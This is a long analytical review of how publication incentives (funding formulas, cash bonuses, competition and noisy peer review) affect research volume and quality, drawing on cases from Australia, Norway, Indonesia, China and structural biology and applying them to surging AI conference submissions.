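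Whether to polish a paper or write another one depends on how the chance of acceptance varies with quality. Arbuzov and colleagues estimate this in a simulation of ICLR 2027; the NeurIPS counts don't show it. They define quality as whatever independent reviewers' judgments of a paper have in common, since nobody can observe it directly. In the simulation, a paper in the top tenth by quality gets in about 75% of the time, and one exactly on the acceptance line about 40% of the time. If reviewers made no errors, the top paper would always get in, and writing more papers just below the line would gain nothing because none would be accepted.

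An author can use the simulated acceptance chances to compare submitting one polished paper with two or three borderline ones. The lower half of the table shows the results if each rejected paper gets a second try with new reviewers.

| | One polished paper | Two borderline papers | Three borderline papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average acceptances, one try | 0.75 | 0.80 | 1.20 |
| Chance of at least one, one try | 75% | 64% | 78% |
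| Average acceptances, two tries | at most 0.94 | 1.28 | 1.92 |
| Chance of at least one, two tries | at most 94% | 87% | 95% |

An author who wants as many acceptances as possible does better writing borderline papers if a polished paper takes more than about 1.9 times as long, which is the ratio of their acceptance probabilities (0.75 to 0.40). If each rejected paper can be resubmitted once, the threshold is about 1.5 times. An author who needs only one acceptance does better polishing a single paper, unless three borderline papers take no longer to write.

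The calculation leaves out the time other researchers spend reviewing the extra papers. ICLR 2027 papers had about three reviews each by early November, and Arbuzov and colleagues allow three hours for a review, so every additional submission takes about nine hours of reviewing. Authors also overestimate their papers' chances. When Beygelzimer and colleagues surveyed NeurIPS authors in 2021, the median author put a paper's chance of acceptance at about 70%, nearly three times the actual rate. This overconfidence might lead authors to stop polishing their papers too soon.

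The committee experiments didn't test whether authors behave as this arithmetic suggests, but there is some indirect evidence that they do. *Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit* (2026) cites Zhang and colleagues, who traced much of a conference's reviewing load to resubmitted borderline papers.

Chance also matters more to people with short publication lists. If a doctoral student submits three borderline papers once each, there is a 22% chance that none is accepted and a 6% chance that all three are. A professor with thirty such papers would get between 9 and 15 acceptances about four times in five. Two equally good students can therefore finish with very different records, while luck mostly averages out for professors. For this reason, Cortes and Lawrence warn against judging individuals, especially early-career researchers, by their number of papers at top conferences.

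### How well reviewers reject weak papers

These results do not mean that a bad paper will be accepted if its author submits it often enough. When one committee rejected a paper in 2021, the other also rejected it 85% of the time. But because most papers are rejected, a committee that rejected papers at random at the same rate would have agreed 77% of the time.

Citations provide better evidence. Seven years later, Cortes and Lawrence looked up how often other researchers had cited the 2014 submissions. Among the 414 accepted papers, reviewers' scores had no detectable relationship with citations (a correlation of 0.05). Among the rejected papers they could trace, the correlation was 0.22, which is weak but too large to attribute to chance. Cortes and Lawrence conclude that reviewers were good at identifying poor papers but not good ones. Part of the difference may arise because accepted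 papers span a narrower range of scores, which tends to hide a correlation. Reviewers also rejected some very influential papers, one of which received more citations than all but two of the accepted ones.

Reviewers can filter out errors when there is a right answer to check. *Cooperation between Referees and Authors Increases Peer Review Accuracy* describes a game in which members of six research laboratories at Johns Hopkins University solved problems and reviewed one another's solutions. Of the solutions reviewers accepted, 78% were correct, compared with 39% of those they rejected. Machine learning reviewers have a harder job because they must also judge whether a correct result matters.

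The advice to write more, weaker papers is less sound if reviewers can recognise weak ones. Suppose that a hasty paper has a 5% chance of acceptance, a borderline paper 40% and a polished paper in the top tenth 75%. An author would then need 15 hasty papers to expect as many acceptances as from one polished paper. Raising a paper from hopeless to borderline would multiply its chances by eight, while raising it from borderline to the top tenth would not even double them. Noisy reviewing therefore gives authors a good reason to make a paper borderline but rather little reason to improve it further, which favours competent, unambitious work over junk.

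### Lower scores for novel proposals

Submitting repeatedly evens out an author's luck but doesn't remove a bias that reviewers share. Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016), in *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, tested for such a bias in a real competition for research funding at an American medical school. They randomly assigned 15 of 150 short proposals on endocrine disease to each of 142 researchers at the school, which gave 2,130 pairs of proposal and evaluator. Evaluators rated each proposal's likely impact from 1 to 10 without knowing who had written it or who else was scoring it.

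To measure novelty, the team hired a librarian to label every proposal with standard medical keywords. They then calculated the share of each proposal's keyword pairs that had never appeared together in PubMed, a database of biomedical articles. After adjusting for the evaluator, the topic and the applicant's record, they found that the most novel proposal would score about 2.7 points lower than the least novel, a large gap given that scores had a standard deviation of 2.6. Most of the gap came from the most novel fifth of proposals. Among the more conventional ones, a little extra novelty raised the score.

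Evaluators were randomly assigned to proposals, so friendly or hostile ones could not choose what they scored. This supports the causal claim that evaluators gave lower scores to proposals closer to their own field, with a difference of about a point between the closest and the most distant. Novelty could not be randomly assigned, so the novelty result rests on statistical adjustment in a smaller set of 689 pairs. Boudreau and colleagues concede that very novel ideas may really be less promising on average.

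Evaluators' scores varied no more for novel proposals than for conventional ones. Similarly, *Is novel research worth doing?*, a study of peer review at 49 journals, found that reviewers disagreed no more about novel manuscripts than about others. If evaluators mark novelty down unfairly, they seem to share the bias, so adding reviewers would not correct it. Sending the same idea to another panel would also help less than it helps a borderline paper at NeurIPS.

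A researcher who must win grants would have good reason to respond to low scores by proposing something safer. Boudreau and colleagues studied a single round of proposals in one branch of medicine, so they could not see whether low scores changed what applicants proposed next.

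## What happened when countries and fields rewarded papers or speed

Several governments have paid universities or scientists for publishing, and specialists in publication statistics have compared what researchers published before and after. The researchers under these schemes had real money and careers at stake, unlike the students who guessed the colours of tiles. But countries don't adopt such schemes at random, and governments usually change other things at the same time. These natural experiments vary a good deal in how much they can establish.

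### Australia's price for a paper

In the 1990s, the Australian government set aside about 5% of its block grant to universities for research. It divided this money using a formula that at first counted only outside income. Universities began reporting their publications in 1993, and in 1995 the government added publication counts and research student numbers to the formula.

In *What happens when funding is linked to publication counts?* (2004), Linda Butler calculated how much government funding each publication brought an Australian university. In 1996 the government allocated A$32.1 million across 42,259 units of publication, or A$761 each. It then narrowed the list of eligible publications to four types, and from 2001 it distributed far more money through the formulas, so that by 2002 a refereed article brought its university A$3,307. A book earned five times as much, and a refereed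 conference paper earned the same as an article. The journal made no difference, so an article in *Nature* earned the same as one in an obscure refereed journal. According to Butler's *Modifying publication practices in response to funding formulas* (2003), many universities passed the money on to the departments, or even the individuals, who had earned it.

To see how academics responded, Butler sorted the journals in the Science Citation Index database into four equal groups by how often other papers cited their articles. She then tracked Australian universities' share of the world's papers in each group.

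| Journals, by citations per paper | Change in share, 1981–85 to 1988–92 | Change in share, 1989–93 to 1996–2000 |
|---|---|---|
| Most cited quarter | −2% | +28% |
| Second quarter | −8% | +15% |
| Third quarter | +22% | +55% |
| Least cited quarter | −4% | +100% |

If the universities had started with 100 papers in each group and grown by the percentages in the last column, they would have ended with 128, 115, 155 and 200. The number of papers in the most cited journals would have risen by 28, but their share of the total would have fallen from 25% to 21%, while the share in the least cited journals would have risen from 25% to 33%. The average paper would have appeared in a less cited journal even though the number of papers grew in every group. Much of the later dispute depends on whether one looks at the average or the total.

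Butler had good reasons to connect the growth with the formula. Australia's national research agency, hospitals and government laboratories had no such formula, and none of them shows a turning point in the same years. The growth appeared in every broad field. University staff numbers were rising no faster than before, and the colleges that had become universities after a 1988 reform produced less than a third of the extra papers. The comparison with other sectors is the strongest evidence, because it shows that something specific to universities changed. But it can't separate the effect of the publication count from the effects of other pressures on universities in those years, when money was very tight.

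Universities reacted differently to the same formula. At Adelaide, the share of papers in the least cited journals tripled, while the share in the most cited ones rose by 23%. James Cook University grew fastest in the most cited journals. Butler attributes these differences to the other signals academics received from grant panels, promotion committees and their own disciplines.

In 1999 the government proposed dropping publication counts, on the grounds that they had probably increased volume "at the expense of quality". The committee representing the universities objected, and the government kept the counts. More than half of the committee's members received an above-average share of their formula funding from publications, and one received over 40% of its formula funding that way.

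### The dispute over citations

Butler's *Explaining Australia's increased share of ISI publications* (2003) reported that Australia's share of the world's papers had risen by 25% in a decade. More seriously, it reported that Australia's rank for citation impact among 11 rich countries had fallen from sixth in 1988 to tenth by 1993. Butler blamed a culture of evaluation that tied funding to paper counts. The case became the standard warning against paying for publications.

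Van den Besselaar, Heyman and Sandström (2017), in *Perverse effects of output-based research funding?*, repeated the analysis with a longer run of data and rejected this conclusion. They found that Australia's share of papers and its research quality, measured by citations, both rose after the reforms. They concluded that if paying for output affects quality at all, the effect is positive.

The *Journal of Informetrics* printed comments alongside the article, including one by Hicks titled *What year?*. The critics said that Butler had looked too early to see the effect of the policy. Butler replied that universities knew what was coming and had changed their behaviour well before the formula took effect, as Purnell (2019) recounts in *The effect of the Indonesian higher education evaluation system on conference proceedings*. Butler also denied that a paper in a low-impact journal is necessarily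 a poor one. That is reasonable, but it weakens the popular version of the Australian story, because it means that a move towards less cited journals is weak evidence that the research got worse. Another commentator, Martin, tried to reconcile the two sides and thought that the critics had somewhat overstated Butler's claims, according to *Quantity versus quality in publication activity* (Gareev and Peker, 2023).

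Australia's citation impact relative to the world was falling before publication counts entered the formula. In January 1996, barely a year after that change, the Bureau of Industry Economics, a government research body, published *Australian Science*, which found an abrupt downturn from the late 1980s and declines in 15 of 20 scientific fields. Denmark, Norway and Sweden had suffered similar falls. The bureau also found that papers per researcher had recently gone down in Australia, which is hard to reconcile with academics rushing to publish. Butler knew about the early decline, having co-written a review of Australia's citations between 1985 and 1992. That review worried the Australian Academy of Science enough to commission an inquiry in February 1995.

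Anticipation of the formula might explain a year or two of this, but probably not a fall that was under way in the 1980s, and certainly not the same fall in Scandinavia. So the evidence favours van den Besselaar and colleagues on citation impact, and there is little reason to think the formula caused the decline. The evidence favours Butler on how universities behaved, since they published more and the extra papers went disproportionately into less cited journals. The finding that they published more is fairly secure. The finding about journals is somewhat less so, because the pattern varied between universities.

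The critics' stronger suggestion, that the formula improved quality, is no better supported than Butler's. It relies on changes across a whole country after a reform, when many other things were changing too. *Australian research output in Economics & Business* (2017) makes the same objection to crediting the funding system with Australia's gains in those two fields, and illustrates it by comparing Australia with other countries.

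Whether quantity and quality appear to trade off also depends on how quality is measured. Gareev and Peker studied Russian regions from 2009 to 2021 and found that regions with more papers per researcher had a smaller share of them in top journals, but their field-adjusted citation rates tended to be higher, up to a point. *Testing the trade-off between productivity and quality in research activities* (2018) reports that scientists who publish more also score higher on quality. Comparing scientists in this way can't show the effect of a target, because able scientists with good equipment may write more and better papers whether or not anyone pays them by the paper.

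### Weighted points in Norway, equal credit in Indonesia

Norway introduced its own formula in 2005, and its designers knew about Australia's experience. Schneider's *Publications or Citations* (2015) describes how the formula sorts journals and book publishers into two levels. Publications in the upper level earn more points, and that level is limited to the leading outlets in each field, which account for up to about a fifth of the field's publications worldwide. Institutions divide a paper's points according to its authors, so adding a coauthor from another university doesn't create extra money.

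The weighting might change which plan is better for the hypothetical researcher who could write either six quick papers or one careful paper and two quick ones. With equal rewards, the quick plan is better, with 1.5 expected acceptances compared with 1.2 for the mixed plan. If the careful paper goes to an upper-level journal that earns three points, and its chance of acceptance is still 70%, the mixed plan is worth 0.7 × 3 + 0.5 = 2.6 points, while the quick plan is still worth 1.5.

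Schneider, Aagaard and Bloch (2016) found in *What happens when national research funding is linked to differentiated publication counts?* that Norwegian output rose, citation impact stayed stable, and researchers did not shift towards the least cited journals. Reviewers of the field have generally taken this as evidence that weighting works. *Science of science* (2022), a survey of citation research, identifies the weighting as the important difference between the two countries.

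Van den Besselaar and Sandström (2017), in *Counterintuitive effects of incentives?*, objected that the article's own evidence contradicts its conclusion, and Schneider, Aagaard and Bloch (2017) answered in a one-page reply. The comparison is weak in treating Australia as the country where unweighted counting lowered citation impact. If the formula didn't do that, there was no damage for the Norwegian weights to prevent. Still, Norway paid for papers for a decade without visible harm to citations, and without much benefit either. Schneider calls the rise in Norway's citation impact "meagre", compared with a considerable rise in output. Norway's government wanted more international publications, so for its purposes this was a success.

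Denmark copied the model with few changes, and the Technical University of Denmark complained that it rewarded quantity when the university already excelled in citations. Schneider checked this against papers from 2009 and found that the university would have gained more from a citation-based formula, but that it also gained the most under the existing one. Strong institutions can do well under paper counts, at least when the counts are weighted.

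Indonesia is a more useful warning for computing, because its academics responded by publishing more conference papers. Purnell found that official guidelines from 2012, 2014 and 2017 encouraged academics to publish in internationally indexed outlets but did not distinguish journal articles from conference papers. Conference papers' share of Indonesia's output then rose far above world norms, which happened in no other south-east Asian country. Indonesia also hosted a growing proportion of the conferences where its academics published most.

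Purnell checked the pattern in three databases, in case one of them had started to cover more Indonesian conferences. Purnell thinks the most likely explanation is that conference papers were quicker and easier to get accepted. Purnell did not assess the papers themselves, so the study is evidence only that researchers turn to the easiest kind of publication that counts. Papers at the top AI conferences are not easy to get accepted, but a rule that gives the same credit to any indexed conference would encourage the same response in AI.

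### Cash for papers in China

Chinese universities went further than any national formula and paid authors directly. Quan, Chen and Shu (2017), in *Publish or impoverish*, collected reward policies from 100 Chinese universities and found payments of 30 to 165,000 US dollars for a single paper. By 2016 an article in *Nature* or *Science* earned its author nearly $44,000 on average. Many universities also required papers in indexed journals for promotion and, in many cases, for a doctorate. Some South Korean researchers could earn up to $17,000 for an article in *Nature* or *Science*.

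*Changing Incentives to Publish* (Franzoni, Scellato and Stephan, 2011) found that researchers in countries that introduced cash bonuses for publishing submitted more papers to *Science*, but the journal did not accept more of them. The bonuses therefore seem to have encouraged more attempts, which the journal's editors and reviewers had to handle. Researchers may also have done better work that *Science* still turned down, but a bonus gives them a reason to submit a paper whatever its quality, since they lose very little if it is rejected.

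In February 2020 China's education and science ministries told universities to stop paying cash for publications and to stop using counts of indexed papers or journal prestige as the direct basis for hiring, promotion or degrees. Evaluators were to read a small number of representative works instead. The science ministry still valued some venues, and it included papers presented at top academic conferences among the kinds it wanted to encourage. The reform was therefore less of a threat to an AI researcher with several NeurIPS papers than to a chemist with many ordinary articles.

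No evaluation published up to 2026 seems to isolate the effect of the instructions. Doing so would be difficult because every Chinese university received them at once, leaving no obvious comparison group, and they arrived at the start of the pandemic. Universities also had reasons to comply formally while their committees kept counting papers. Chelikavada and Bennett (2025), in *Cultural Differences and Perverse Incentives in Science Create a Bad Mix*, write that the old behaviour persisted in 2024, but they pool the years from 2010 to 2024 and don't compare the periods before and after the reform.

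### Concentration of papers at computing conferences

Chelikavada and Bennett are among the few to look for national incentives in computing. They collected the names of everyone who had published a paper at seven Association for Computing Machinery conferences. The conferences cover human-computer interaction, robotics, graphics and data mining, and do not include NeurIPS, ICML or ICLR.

For each four-year window, the study calculated every author's publication rate, with a discount for people who publish year after year. It measured how unequal the rates were with the Gini index, which is 0 if everyone publishes equally and close to 1 if a few people publish nearly everything. The index came out between 0.60 and 0.77, which the study treats as a sign that some researchers may be gaming the system. But science normally has a few prolific authors and many occasional ones. A professor who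 co-authors papers with ten students will also look prolific, since the study counts a whole paper for each co-author.

Chelikavada and Bennett found that China and South Korea stood out at the human-robot interaction conference, where their inequality differed from the comparison figure by 123% and 101%. They write that these two countries were consistently highest at every conference, and attribute this to national rewards for publishing. Their table doesn't show the two countries highest at every conference. At UIST, a conference on user interfaces, South Korea's figure was about 5%, below those of the United States and Japan. At UbiComp, on ubiquitous computing, China's was under 4%, also below both. Australia, which they placed in the group of countries with less research spending, reached 97% at the graphics conference.

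Another weakness is that Chelikavada and Bennett identified authors by first and last name alone. Many Chinese and Korean researchers have the same name in Roman letters, so the program may have merged several occasional authors into one prolific author. This error would be more common in the two countries under suspicion.

The study's most concrete finding was incidental. While checking the human-robot interaction papers, the researchers found eight nearly identical pairs, with the same authors in a different order and reused images. All were from Chinese institutions, and the researchers reported them to the publisher. These sixteen papers show that reviewers missed duplicates, but not that cash or promotion rules produced them. The rest of the study is about how papers are distributed between people, which is not necessarily related to the papers' quality.

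### Retractions and the pressure to publish

If pressure to publish drives people to cheat or cut corners, journals should retract more papers from the places where that pressure is greatest. Fanelli, Costas and Larivière (2015) tested this in *Misconduct Policies, Academic Culture and Career Stage* by comparing papers retracted or corrected in 2010 and 2011 with ordinary papers from the same journals.

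The results mostly went against the theory. Productive researchers and those with high-impact work were less likely to have a paper retracted and more likely to publish a correction, which usually fixes an honest mistake. The same was true of researchers in countries believed to have the strongest pressure to publish.

Retractions were more common in countries where institutions paid individuals for their publications, in countries without a national policy on research integrity, and among researchers at the start of their careers. Greater pressure could explain the higher rate among these researchers, but so could having less experience and less protection when a paper goes wrong.

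Fanelli and colleagues' study is better evidence against the simple explanation than for any particular alternative. A retraction requires somebody to notice a problem and a journal to act, so a country with few retractions may have careful scientists or inattentive editors. Retractions are also rare, and they reflect fraud and gross error, not the much larger number of thin or hurried papers that a quantity target might produce. The contrast between cash rewards and general pressure to publish fits the Chinese evidence, but countries that pay cash differ from those that don't in many ways that a statistical comparison can't fully remove.

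### Races to solve protein structures

The clearest evidence that a reward can lower quality comes from structural biology, where scientists are rewarded for being first. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Race to the Bottom*, used the Protein Data Bank, a public archive of the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and similar molecules. They found that projects that came second were nearly 20% less likely to appear in a top journal and received 21% fewer citations, according to the business school magazine Kellogg Insight (2025).

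The archive is useful because it includes standard measures of how well each team did its work. Biologists fit a model of the molecule to experimental data. One measure is resolution, the smallest distance between layers of the crystal that the experiment can detect, so a lower figure means a sharper picture. Another is how well the model matches data that the team left out of the fitting, much like a held-out test set in machine learning. Resolution doesn't depend on how persuasive the paper is or how interesting the protein is.

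Competition is harder to observe, since rival teams work in secret. Hill and Stein reasoned that attractive projects draw more rivals. They estimated each structure's potential by predicting its future citations from facts a biologist would know in advance, such as the type of protein, the organism and the number of earlier papers about the protein. They then tested whether projects with more potential drew more rivals, using the archive's dated records, which show when separate teams were working on the same protein at the same time.

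Structures near the top of the range of potential (the 90th percentile) were 4 percentage points, or 60%, more likely to be part of a race than structures near the bottom (the 10th). Teams finished the high-potential structures more than two months sooner, but the quality of those structures was about 0.7 standard deviations lower. If quality scores follow a bell curve, a typical high-potential structure is worse than about three-quarters of low-potential ones.

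Important proteins might be harder to solve, but adjusting for difficulty changed Hill and Stein's results little. Their stronger evidence comes from structural genomics teams, which were not racing. The US government funds these teams to map a wide variety of proteins, and they publish only about 20% of their structures in journals, against more than 80% for everyone else. If difficulty explained the gap, the link between potential and quality should be as strong for these teams, but it is weaker. Part of the 0.7 gap between attractive and unattractive projects may still come from difficulty or some other cause, so the effect of competition itself could be smaller.

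Hill and Stein also ran a survey experiment in which researchers in several sciences, not only biology, read about projects with randomly varied levels of competition. Those who believed a project was highly competitive expected to work faster and do fewer checks. These answers are about imagined projects, but because the level of competition was random, differences in project difficulty can't explain them.

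Later teams usually repaired the damage before long by depositing better structures of the same proteins. Each repair cost more than it would have cost the first team to slow down, because it nearly always takes a whole new experiment, at about $120,000. Hill and Stein estimate that researchers have spent between $2.3 billion and $6.6 billion on these repairs since 1971, which at that price is roughly 19,000 to 55,000 experiments.

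### What carries over to AI

None of these cases concerns AI researchers directly. The Australian formula paid for refereed conference papers, but Butler's figures come from journal databases and include very little computing research. There seems to be no equally clean natural experiment on research quality in AI.

The effect on volume is the finding that applies best to AI. Universities or researchers produced more of whatever earned credit in Australia, Norway and Indonesia, and authors submitted more when cash was on offer. But AI departments seldom count all papers equally. A hiring committee that counts only papers at top conferences, as CSRankings does, is using something like Norway's upper level alone. AI is therefore more likely to see what Franzoni and colleagues saw at *Science*, more submissions to the same few venues, than Australia's drift towards weaker outlets. A journal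 editor can reject extra submissions at a glance, but at NeurIPS or ICLR they go to volunteer reviewers, whose judgement is already noisy enough to make another attempt worthwhile.

The race to publish probably carries over to AI, where researchers often work on the same problem at the same time and fear being second. The penalty for losing should be smaller than in structural biology, because a protein has one structure to find, while two teams can solve a machine learning problem by different methods and both publish. But flawed work is corrected less reliably in AI. A biologist who needs a sharper structure will make one and deposit it in the same archive, where anyone can compare the two scores. An AI team that beats a flawed method may never discover that the original comparison was unfair.

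Some of the data needed to repeat Hill and Stein's study in AI are available. Dated preprints show which teams were working on similar ideas, and researchers could estimate a topic's potential from its early citations. But there is no measure of how carefully each team worked, since a hasty team can still report a high benchmark result. Researchers would have to independently rerun the experiments from a large sample of papers and compare places that changed their reward rules with places that did not.

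## Whether researchers produce more papers than before

If quantity targets have made AI researchers write more, conference submissions should have risen, and they have risen fast. ICLR received about 1,000 submissions in 2018 and counted 19,525 valid ones for its 2026 conference (ICLR, 2026), which is growth of about 45% a year. NeurIPS submissions grew by about 18% a year, from 9,467 in 2020 to 21,575 in 2025. ICML probably received about 25,000 in 2026. That estimate is based on *On Violations of LLM Review Policies*, in which Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues (2026), who organised the conference, report rejecting 497 papers, about 2% of submissions, because their authors had broken the rules on using AI to review papers. Because the 2% is rounded, the true total could be anywhere from 20,000 to 33,000.

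In October 2026, Hiemstra (2026) posted that ICLR 2027 had received 60,000 submissions, and attached a screenshot in which another researcher, Denny Zhou, wrote that this was more than all previous years combined. The table in the screenshot ends at 55,972, which is probably the total for 2013 to 2026, since it is much too high for 2026 alone. The organisers' count may be lower because they exclude papers in the wrong format, but even 50,000 would be two and a half times the previous year's number.

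### Repeat attempts, newcomers and prolific authors

These totals include resubmissions of rejected papers, so they don't show how many new papers researchers wrote. If authors resubmitted each paper until a conference accepted it, with the same chance each time, a paper would need an average of three attempts at an acceptance rate of one third and four at a rate of one quarter. A fall in the acceptance rate from a third to a quarter would therefore raise submissions by a third, even if researchers wrote no more papers.

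Resubmission has probably contributed a good deal to the growth in submissions. *Position* (Chen, Duan and colleagues, 2025), a critique of how AI conferences work, shows that acceptances at NeurIPS have grown roughly linearly while rejections have grown almost exponentially. Authors also withdrew 5,042 papers from ICLR 2026, about a quarter of submissions, and could send them elsewhere.

More people are submitting, too. The organisers of ICLR write that much of the recent rise at machine learning conferences comes from papers on which no author is qualified to review, usually because none of them has published at a major AI conference. About 20% of submissions to ICLR 2026 (about 3,900 papers) had no author on the programme committee, though a few of these may have come from experienced people who didn't review that year. Papers without a committee member among their authors were accepted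 about half as often as other papers. About 40% of them had an author who had submitted several such papers.

Fewer than 0.2% of authors submitted more than 20 papers to ICLR 2026, but they could still account for a noticeable share of the total. *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?* (Verma, 2026) reports that AAAI, another large AI conference, received nearly 29,000 submissions from 75,000 authors for 2026. If ICLR had the same ratio of authors to papers, it had about 50,000 authors, and 0.2% of them is 100 people. If each of those 100 people submitted 25 papers and none of them wrote together, they would appear on 2,500 submissions, or 13% of the total. Prolific authors often write with one another, so the real share is probably smaller.

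A tripling in one year is harder to explain by newcomers alone. ICLR 2027 allowed each author only one paper without a qualified reviewer on the team. If newcomers had supplied all the extra papers, more than 40,000 separate teams would have had to submit one each, compared with fewer than 4,000 such papers the year before. So experienced authors probably submitted more as well, as one would expect if AI tools have halved the time some projects take. However, the ICLR organisers say that much of the growth in machine learning research came before AI tools could do a substantial part of the work.

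### The estimate of 4.5 papers a year

Chen and colleagues also write that publication rates per author in AI have more than doubled in a decade, to over 4.5 papers a year. They used CSRankings data for 2015 to 2024 and divided the number of papers each year at 13 conferences, including NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, by the number of "effective faculties" in AI. A professor who publishes in n areas of computer science adds 1/n to the faculty count of each, so someone active in both computer vision and databases adds half a person to AI. Each paper counts in full, however many people wrote it.

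There were 21,400 AI papers in 2024, so a rate just above 4.5 implies about 4,700 effective professors. The denominator leaves out the doctoral students, postdocs and company researchers who write many of these papers, so the rate is papers per professor, not papers per author.

The difference between papers per professor and papers per student matters because professors can expand their groups. If a professor has four students who each finish one paper a year, the professor's rate is four. If the group grows to eight students who work as before, the professor's rate doubles, though each student still finishes one paper a year. Professors with the largest groups would therefore look the most productive by the first measure.

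In the same data, the number of effective AI professors nearly doubled over the decade and the number of papers per professor more than doubled, so the total number of AI papers rose roughly fourfold. In proportional terms, about half of this growth came from more professors and half from more papers per professor. The increase in papers per professor could reflect bigger groups, more work from company laboratories, faster research or thinner papers.

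Comparing AI with other areas of computer science is more informative than the headline figure. Papers per professor stayed fairly stable in theory, systems and interdisciplinary areas, and by 2024 the AI rate was more than twice as high. Professors in those areas also face tenure committees, and CSRankings counts their papers too, so a general pressure to publish can't explain why only AI's rate rose sharply. The pressure may be stronger in AI, or AI researchers may find it easier to respond because they can run experiments quickly and have more money for students. Chen and colleagues project that the rate will exceed six papers by 2030, but they do this by extending the exponential curve another six years, and the curve can't show whether the causes of the growth will last.

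### How a list of papers gets longer

Chen and colleagues' calculation leaves out students, who are under the most pressure to publish many papers. Their publication lists have grown in other sciences. Evolutionary biologists whom France's national research centre hired as junior researchers in 2015 had published almost twice as many articles as those it hired in 2003. Some observers took this as a sign of "salami slicing", or dividing one study into several thin papers.

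Leibel (2026), in *More Papers, Not More Output*, points out that lists can also grow because people share more papers. If every author lists every paper, then

average papers per CV = (papers × authors per paper) / researchers.

Suppose 100 researchers publish 100 papers a year between them, with two authors on each. Each researcher's CV gains an average of two papers a year. If the same researchers later publish 100 papers a year with four authors on each, the average rises to four, but the group still produces one paper per person a year.

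A quantity target could produce this change by itself. If a department asks each researcher for four papers a year, four colleagues who have each written one can all reach the target by putting all four names on every paper. The papers are no worse, although three of the four names on each may not belong there. Under fractional counting, each colleague would still score one.

The AAAI figures show how much the two measures can differ. With 29,000 submissions and 75,000 authors, there were 0.39 submissions per person. If papers had five authors on average, the average author's name was on 1.9 submissions; if they had four, it was on 1.5. Leibel regards papers per researcher as the ideal measure, but nobody can calculate it for science as a whole because there is no universal register of researchers. A conference can calculate it from its own records, and if the organisers published the number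 of different authors each year alongside the number of submissions, outsiders could see how much of the growth comes from extra people.

### A study of early careers since 1996

Leibel tested whether early-career researchers' longer publication lists reflect more output, using records from universities and other research institutions in North America, western Europe, Australia and New Zealand. The hard part of such a study is matching papers to people, which databases do with error-prone software based on names, affiliations and co-authors. Leibel used two databases that identify authors in different ways, Scopus and OpenAlex, and kept only the people on whom both databases agreed.

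Leibel began by matching papers that appeared exactly once in each database, then required each author's profile in one database to correspond to a single profile in the other, with the same year of first publication. In the main analysis, the lists of papers also had to be identical, which left 90,735 researchers. Allowing the lists to differ by about a tenth gave a sample of more than 200,000.

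Leibel grouped researchers by the year of their first paper, from 1996 to 2015, and counted the articles, reviews and conference papers each published in the ten years that followed. The study included only people who went on publishing for at least ten years.

To divide the credit, Leibel assumed that authors appear in order of contribution, except that the last author, often the head of the group, did the second-largest share. The shares come from a formula called the A-index. For a paper with n authors, the person ranked i in contribution receives

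(1/n) × (1/i + 1/(i + 1) + … + 1/n).

For a paper with four authors, the formula gives the first author 52% of the credit, the last author 27%, the second 15% and the third 6%. Equal division would give each of them 25%. The formula suits early-career researchers, who are often first authors and do much of the work. When a team doubles from four to eight people, the first author's share falls from 52% to 34%, whereas equal division would halve it.

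The table compares researchers who started publishing in 1996–1999 with those who started in 2011–2014.

| Field | Papers per researcher | Authors per paper | Output adjusted for co-authors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry and materials science | +46% | +62% | +8% |
| Earth and environmental sciences | +39% | +46% | −4% |
| Engineering | +44% | +47% | −3% |
| Health sciences | +40% | +56% | +1% |
| Life sciences | +22% | +39% | −9% |

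Researchers in the later group had one or two more papers after ten years than those in the earlier group, but their papers also had more co-authors. When Leibel divided the credit for each paper among its co-authors, most of the increase disappeared. Only the 8% rise in chemistry and the 9% fall in the life sciences were statistically significant.

The rise in chemistry disappeared when Leibel repeated the analysis in 16 versions for each field, varying the database, the rules for sharing credit among middle authors, the strictness of the matching and the definition of an active researcher. Chemistry's trend was close to zero, and no field had a reliable increase. The decline in the life sciences remained. When Leibel counted the first five years of a career, which brought in many people who left research early, the decline was clearer, and it was reliable in chemistry, the earth sciences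 and the life sciences.

Some countries, most notably Italy and Spain, differed from the overall pattern. Leibel suggests that researchers there moved from local journals to the international ones that the databases cover, which would look like a rise in output. In the United States, Britain, France and Germany, which supplied more than 60% of the sample, adjusted output did not rise in any field.

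An older study had reached the same conclusion using a third database, Web of Science. Fanelli and Larivière, two of the three researchers behind the study of retractions, published *Researchers' individual publication rate has not increased in a century* in 2016. They followed people who began publishing between 1900 and 1998, sampling those with highly distinctive names to avoid confusing one person with another. When they divided the credit for each paper equally among its co-authors, papers per person did not rise over the century, even among those who started after 1980.

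Each study makes up for a weakness in the other. Distinctive names are more common in some countries than in others, but Leibel's matching includes people with ordinary names. Dividing credit equally among co-authors underrates first authors, while Leibel's formula allows for their larger share. Because the two studies use different databases, periods and credit rules, they are unlikely to share the same error. By contrast, research on leading American sociology departments found that output had risen even after an adjustment for co-authors, but it covered a single discipline and a small group of departments.

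Both studies infer who did the work from author lists. If researchers now add more colleagues who did nothing, Leibel's method would credit those colleagues with work done by the real authors, whose output would look flat when it had risen. Leibel knows of no evidence that this practice has become more common, but it would be a natural response to a target and is hard to detect.

### What flat output says about pressure and quality

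These results don't fit well with Smaldino and McElreath's simulation, in which careless laboratories take over because they publish more. If that had been happening in these five fields since the late 1990s, the output of researchers who survived for ten years should have kept rising, even after dividing the credit for each paper among its coauthors, but it didn't.

But the model could still be right about carelessness. Papers may now take more work to write. One analysis that Leibel cites found that life-science articles had more figures and far more supplementary material in 2013 than in the early 1990s. Researchers who cut corners to keep up would publish as many papers as before. Flat output also doesn't show whether the papers are correct. Leibel accepts that salami slicing may have become more common, and argues only that longer CVs are not evidence of it. That seems right, and it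 removes one of the most popular arguments that publication pressure has damaged science.

### How far this applies to AI

Computer science is not one of Leibel's five fields, so the results don't transfer directly to AI. The closest field is engineering, where conference papers also matter, and there the growth in co-authors fully accounted for the longer publication lists. The study leaves out China, which has a large share of AI researchers, because its authors are hard to tell apart by name in databases. Nearly all the work Leibel counted also predates the wide use of AI writing tools. The last group in the main analysis started publishing in 2015 and finished its ten years in 2024, only about two years after these tools came into wide use.

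AI may well have followed the other sciences until the jump at ICLR 2027. Adding students, co-authors and newcomers would produce most of what Chen and colleagues observed, even if no one wrote more papers. The ICLR jump looks different, because neither the number of trained researchers nor the size of their teams triples in a year.

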